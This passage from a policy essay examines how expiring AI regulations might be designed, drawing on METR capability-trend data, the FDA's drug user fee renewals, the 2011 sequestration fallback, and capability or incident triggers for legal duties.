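The government won't necessarily use that influence to make AI safer. In early 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The designation threatened Anthropic's business with other defence contractors as well as its own contract with the department. The department was using its power as a customer to remove a developer's restrictions, and a company that depended on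 government contracts would have found it harder to refuse.

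## How should an expiring AI rule be designed, if one is used?

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that the length of software tasks AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double ten times in three years, an increase of about a thousandfold. The June 2026 draft would have produced only about four rounds of audits in that time, because audits would have started a year after enactment and taken place twice a year.

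A single term can therefore be too long to keep up with the technology and too short to gather enough evidence. Changing its length can't solve both problems, so a drafter also has to decide which parts of the law expire, what replaces them, who reviews them and what continues afterwards.

### Two clocks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures each task in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by how long a human expert takes to do it. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. The best public models now reach about 27 hours. A thousandfold increase would take them to 27,000 hours, or more than thirteen years of full-time work.

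| Months after enactment | Event under the June draft | Growth in time horizon since enactment, if the trend lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | First audits | 10 times |
| 18 | Second audits | 32 times |
| 24 | Third audits | 100 times |
| 30 | Fourth audits | 320 times |
| 36 | Expiry | 1,000 times |

The trend may not last, and small errors in the doubling time compound over ten doublings. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. But a change of up to 10 percent in either direction would put the three-year increase between about 550 and 2,200 times.

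A thousandfold longer time horizon doesn't make a model a thousand times more capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The most serious challenge comes from data on how AI companies use their own models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with estimates based on METR's tests. The tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time were 33 times longer in those estimates than in OpenAI's internal data, and 41 times longer than in Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts. If real-world time horizons double only once a year, they will grow eightfold in three years, which is far less than a thousandfold but could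 still make a law's technical definitions out of date.

A longer term would give Congress more audits, but each round would examine models quite different from the last. On METR's trend, time horizons more than triple in six months. Four rounds covering about five large developers would produce about twenty audits. That should be enough to answer questions that go out of date more slowly, such as whether companies follow their own risk plans and whether auditors find problems the companies missed.

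No plausible term would be long enough to show whether the law prevents catastrophes. Suppose the law cuts the annual chance of a catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent. Over the two years in which the main duties applied, the chance of no catastrophe would be about 98 percent with the law and 96 percent without it.

One reason to avoid giving the whole law a single end date is that its parts go out of date at different rates. Thresholds and testing methods may need changes every year, whereas a duty to publish risk plans or keep records can stay useful much longer. If everything expires together, lawmakers have to reopen provisions that still work to fix the outdated ones.

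The drafter also has to choose when the term starts. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June and warns that Congress could override state laws before the government has the methods and assessors to replace them, leaving neither system working for a time. A drafter could prevent this by starting both the override and the three-year term on the day the first auditors begin work. Congress would then get three full years of audits, and developers that wanted the override would have a reason to press officials to license auditors quickly.

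### How drug companies renew their own fees

The United States has renewed one regulatory bargain on a regular schedule for more than thirty years. Companies need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new medicine. In the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, or PDUFA, Congress let the agency charge companies fees and use the money to review their applications faster. In return, the agency agreed to performance goals, and it now aims to decide standard applications within 10 months and the most important ones within 6.

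The authority to collect the fees lasts five years at a time. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024) counts six renewals since 1992. Before each one, the agency and the industry negotiate new goals and set them out in a "commitment letter". Congress then passes a law to continue the fees and usually adds other changes to drug regulation.

The FDA can't collect prescription drug user fees after September 2027 unless a new law is passed, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). Industry representatives described 127 negotiating sessions for the next term, according to Orelli (2026) in *BIO 2026*. The talks had ended by May 2026, and the FDA published the proposed commitment letter for comment in August. Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) gives 15 January 2027 as the deadline for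 sending it to Congress, which leaves lawmakers about eight months to act. Despite similar preparation last time, President Biden signed the renewal on the final day of the old term.

The renewals have changed the programme substantially. At first the agency could spend the fees only on reviewing applications. The Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* describes how Congress extended their use to earlier stages of drug development, then to the first three years after approval. The fourth version removed the three-year limit and concentrated on the safety of medicines already on sale.

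Reviews also became much faster. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) examined 1,355 new medicines approved between 1980 and 2022. The median review took 26.6 months before the 1992 law and 9.9 months after another drug law in 2012. The fees can't explain the whole drop, because Congress and the agency also created faster routes to approval. The share of new medicines that used at least one special designation or faster route rose from 49 percent in the first period to 74 percent in the last.

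The review times are better evidence for paying reviewers and setting goals than for expiry dates, because permanent fees could have paid for the same staff. The expiry date probably helped both sides revise the goals, but we can't tell how much from the review times alone.

Faster reviews may also have led to more safety problems. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues reported in 2008 that medicines approved in the last two months before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Agency staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, giving an AI regulator goals that measure only speed could also compromise safety.

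### The industry's place at the table

Critics of the drug fee law complain that the companies that pay the fees negotiate the terms. The Congressional Research Service says that Congress has generally accepted those terms unchanged, so the agency and the industry decide most of the deal in closed talks before elected lawmakers vote.

The agency holds separate meetings for patients, consumers and researchers, but these may do little to offset the drug industry's influence. Ziaks, Koda and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* that 45 of 54 participants in one round of these meetings had ties to the industry. A tie doesn't prove that a patient group was speaking for a company, since many patients want faster approvals for their own reasons. But Ziaks and colleagues also found that the meetings were mainly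 listening sessions, partly because the public knew little about the talks with industry.

The latest talks show what companies can gain. According to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026), the FDA had wanted a $10 million penalty for companies that first tested a medicine on people abroad. The emerging agreement instead cut fees by $2 million for companies that did so in the United States. At a public meeting in April, participants objected that the proposed agreement included no way to measure whether the fees were producing safer medicines (FDA minutes, 2026).

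The agency would also struggle to let the talks fail, because fees covered 75 percent of the programme's costs in 2023, up from 7 percent in 1993. Congress did include one useful protection, which lets the agency collect and spend the fees only if public funding for the same work stays above a set level. This stops lawmakers from simply replacing taxpayers' money with the industry's.

The drug law's most useful lesson for AI is that the part that expires should be something companies want renewed. Only the law's fees are temporary, while the duty to get approval is permanent. If the fees lapsed, companies would still need approval but would wait longer for it, so they want Congress to renew the law. Under the June AI draft, the developers' duties would have expired, so developers would have had much less to fear from a lapse.

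Congress could copy the drug law by permanently requiring approval before a developer releases a frontier model and letting only the funding for fast reviews expire. This wouldn't work for a duty that developers can meet without government action. The June draft would have let the federal AI centre charge fees to large developers and auditors, but a developer that only has to publish a risk plan may prefer an understaffed centre.

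The result also depends on what happens when a review is late. If the FDA misses a review goal, the medicine stays off the market. OpenAI's proposal would require the government to evaluate a model before release, but Khan points out that the developer could release it anyway if the evaluators missed their deadline. Under that rule, a lapse in the evaluators' funding would help the developer.

A five-year cycle is too slow for the technical parts of an AI law. The drug fee talks alone take more than a year, and AI time horizons would grow tenfold in that time if METR's trend continued. Negotiators could use the five-year cycle to settle staffing and funding, and leave testing methods to a faster process.

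### Reviewers and their access

The reviewer of an expiring law has to report before negotiations over its renewal end. The proposed drug fee agreement includes an independent assessment of the agency's review process, with an interim report due by March 2030 and a final one by March 2032. If the next talks follow the last round's calendar, they will end in about May 2031, so a final report delivered at its deadline would come about ten months too late for the negotiators to use.

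An AI reviewer would also need to see what developers want to keep secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping its competitors, which is reasonable for a public report. But a legislator who read only the public version would have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

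The June draft offered better access. According to the Cato Institute, auditors could have seen unredacted documents and examined the developer's systems and staff. However, the auditors would have lost business if the law expired, and the federal AI centre could have lost its legal basis, so neither would have been neutral about renewing it. The Government Accountability Office would have less at stake, but it would need the same access, as well as technical experts and permission to brief lawmakers in private.

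A five-year term that began with the first audits would let reviewers study about eight rounds of audits and still report a year before expiry. With a three-year term that began at enactment, reviewers who had to report a year before expiry could study two rounds, or three if they worked very quickly.

### What continues after the end date

A savings clause keeps named parts of a law in force after the rest expires. In an AI law, it should at least preserve the duty to keep audit records, the confidentiality of what developers have already submitted, and investigations of earlier violations. It should also specify whether auditors keep their immunity for past work, and require developers to keep monitoring any model that stays protected from lawsuits.

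Letting too much continue after the expiry date, as Congress did with surveillance under Section 702, can defeat the date's purpose. To get lawmakers to act, a drafter has to let something expire that they, or the companies lobbying them, would want to keep.

### A fallback that everyone was supposed to hate

Congress tried to use a very unpleasant fallback in the Budget Control Act of August 2011. The act gave a committee of six Republicans and six Democrats until late November to agree on a plan to reduce the federal deficit. If Congress didn't pass at least $1.2 trillion in savings by the following January, automatic spending cuts would make up the difference over nine years. Half the cuts would fall on defence, which Republicans especially wanted to protect, and half on other programmes, many of which Democrats valued.

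Hardly anyone defended cuts made in this way. Congress meant the threat of them to force a deal, but the committee announced in November that it had failed to reach one. Congress postponed the first cuts by two months. They began on 1 March 2013 and reduced that year's budget by about $85 billion.

The bargaining model described earlier helps explain why the threat failed. Both parties disliked the automatic cuts, but many Republicans disliked tax increases more, and many Democrats would not accept cuts to benefits without tax increases. Each side can prefer a fallback it dislikes to the deal the other side is offering.

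The fallback cuts also fell mostly on people who weren't in the negotiations. In April 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration put air traffic controllers on unpaid leave, which delayed flights. Within a week, Congress let the agency move money to end the delays, while most of the other cuts continued. Lawmakers later relaxed the spending limits for every year from 2014 to 2021. They also prolonged the cuts to Medicare, the health programme for older people, into the 2030s to help pay for other laws.

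If an AI law banned all new frontier models after Congress missed a renewal deadline, developers and their customers would complain at once, and Congress would probably lift the ban as quickly as it dealt with the flight delays. It might do so without replacing the lapsed audits. A milder fallback that removes something developers value, such as their protection from state laws, would be easier to leave in place and therefore a more believable threat.

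### Review without expiry

Regular reviews without an expiry date avoid accidental lapses and let companies plan ahead, but lawmakers can ignore them. A 1976 law requires each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending a national emergency. Neither house held such a vote until 2019, although some emergencies had lasted for decades.

Congress can go further by guaranteeing a vote on repeal while keeping the law in force unless repeal passes. It did this when the United States joined the World Trade Organization. Every five years the government must report on the costs and benefits of membership, and members of Congress can then force a vote on leaving. The House voted to stay by 363 to 56 in 2000 and by 338 to 86 in 2005.

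Those votes gave opponents a hearing without the risk that trade rules would lapse because of a missed deadline. But the only choice was whether to stay or leave, which is a poor way to correct one bad provision. A President who likes a law can also veto its repeal, a problem Elbridge Gerry raised in 1789. For an AI law, Congress could guarantee a vote on amendments proposed by the reviewer as well as on repeal.

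### Thresholds that a regulator can change

Letting a regulator change thresholds would solve some problems without a new law. The July bill would have let officials raise thresholds but not lower them. A fairer version would let officials do both, within limits set by Congress.

Regulators can be slow too. As Khan explains, officials who change binding rules must normally publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons. If this takes a year, a threshold based on what models could do at the start may be badly out of date when it takes effect. Congress could let urgent changes take effect at once but end after six months unless officials complete the full process. If officials missed that deadline, only the changed number in the regulation would expire, and the rest of the law would stay in place.

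Khan also warns that an agency that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from whoever has the most technical knowledge, which in AI is usually the developers. Inviting public comments reduces this risk, although companies can afford to write more of them than anyone else. Slow rulemaking makes rules go out of date, but it also helps protect them from capture.

### Triggers based on capabilities or incidents

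A capability trigger starts a legal duty when a model can do something dangerous, such as carry out a large cyberattack without help. Lawmakers don't have to guess when that will happen, and companies avoid the cost of complying until they build such a model. A trigger can also end a restriction once developers meet a safety standard. Congress never set such a test for ending spaceflight companies' protection from safety rules.

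The capability is hard to measure. ErnestScribbler estimates that one kind of error in measuring how long people take on tasks could move METR's time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That may be tolerable for a trigger based on METR's tests, because at the current doubling rate it would shift the start date by only about four months. Basing the trigger on real work instead would delay the start by at least a year and a half if OpenAI's internal horizon really is 33 times shorter than the tests suggest.

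Good tests are also becoming expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two experts attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. The government can afford that, but someone has to make new tests before models become too capable for the old ones to measure. If nobody does, a trigger may stay off because the tests are so easy that they can't distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one.

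An incident trigger avoids some of these problems because it responds to something that has happened, but lawmakers still have to define an incident. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a law requiring companies to report cyberattacks, the government had not settled which attacks they must report. A trigger that requires a catastrophe also comes too late to prevent the first one.

Near misses would give earlier warning, but if reporting one brings stricter rules, companies have a reason to describe it as a minor fault. Drafters could reduce this problem by applying the stricter rules to all large developers and heavily penalizing any that hide an incident. A company that reported honestly would then be no worse off than its competitors.

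Triggers based on the government's own actions may be the easiest to check. The drug fee law makes its fees depend on public funding. An AI law could similarly suspend its override of state laws if officials licensed no auditors within a year, or if Congress stopped funding the office in charge. Anyone could check either condition without testing a model.

### Matching designs to aims

Most laws have more than one aim, so a drafter can combine these devices. The table shows the most suitable design for each aim and the main way that design could fail.

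| Aim | Design | Main way it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical definitions current | A regulator can raise or lower thresholds within limits set by Congress | Slow procedures or pressure from developers |
| Make lawmakers reconsider an override of state law | The override expires but federal duties continue | Congress extends the override and asks for nothing in return |
| Avoid a gap between state and federal rules | The override starts only when federal audits can start | Officials license weak auditors to meet the condition |
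| Give developers a reason to support renewal | Approval is a permanent duty, but the fees for fast reviews expire | Developers gain too much say over the terms |
| Learn how well audits work | A five-year term starts with the first audits, and an independent report is due a year before it ends | Reviewers lack access, or lawmakers ignore them |
| Keep a safety duty from lapsing by accident | The duty has no end date, but Congress must vote on proposed changes | Lawmakers reject useful changes and the duty becomes outdated |
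| Prepare for dangerous capabilities that models don't yet have | A duty starts when a model passes a set test | The test misses the danger |
| Respond to an immediate danger | Officials issue short orders that they can renew on new findings | An order lapses because officials miss a deadline |
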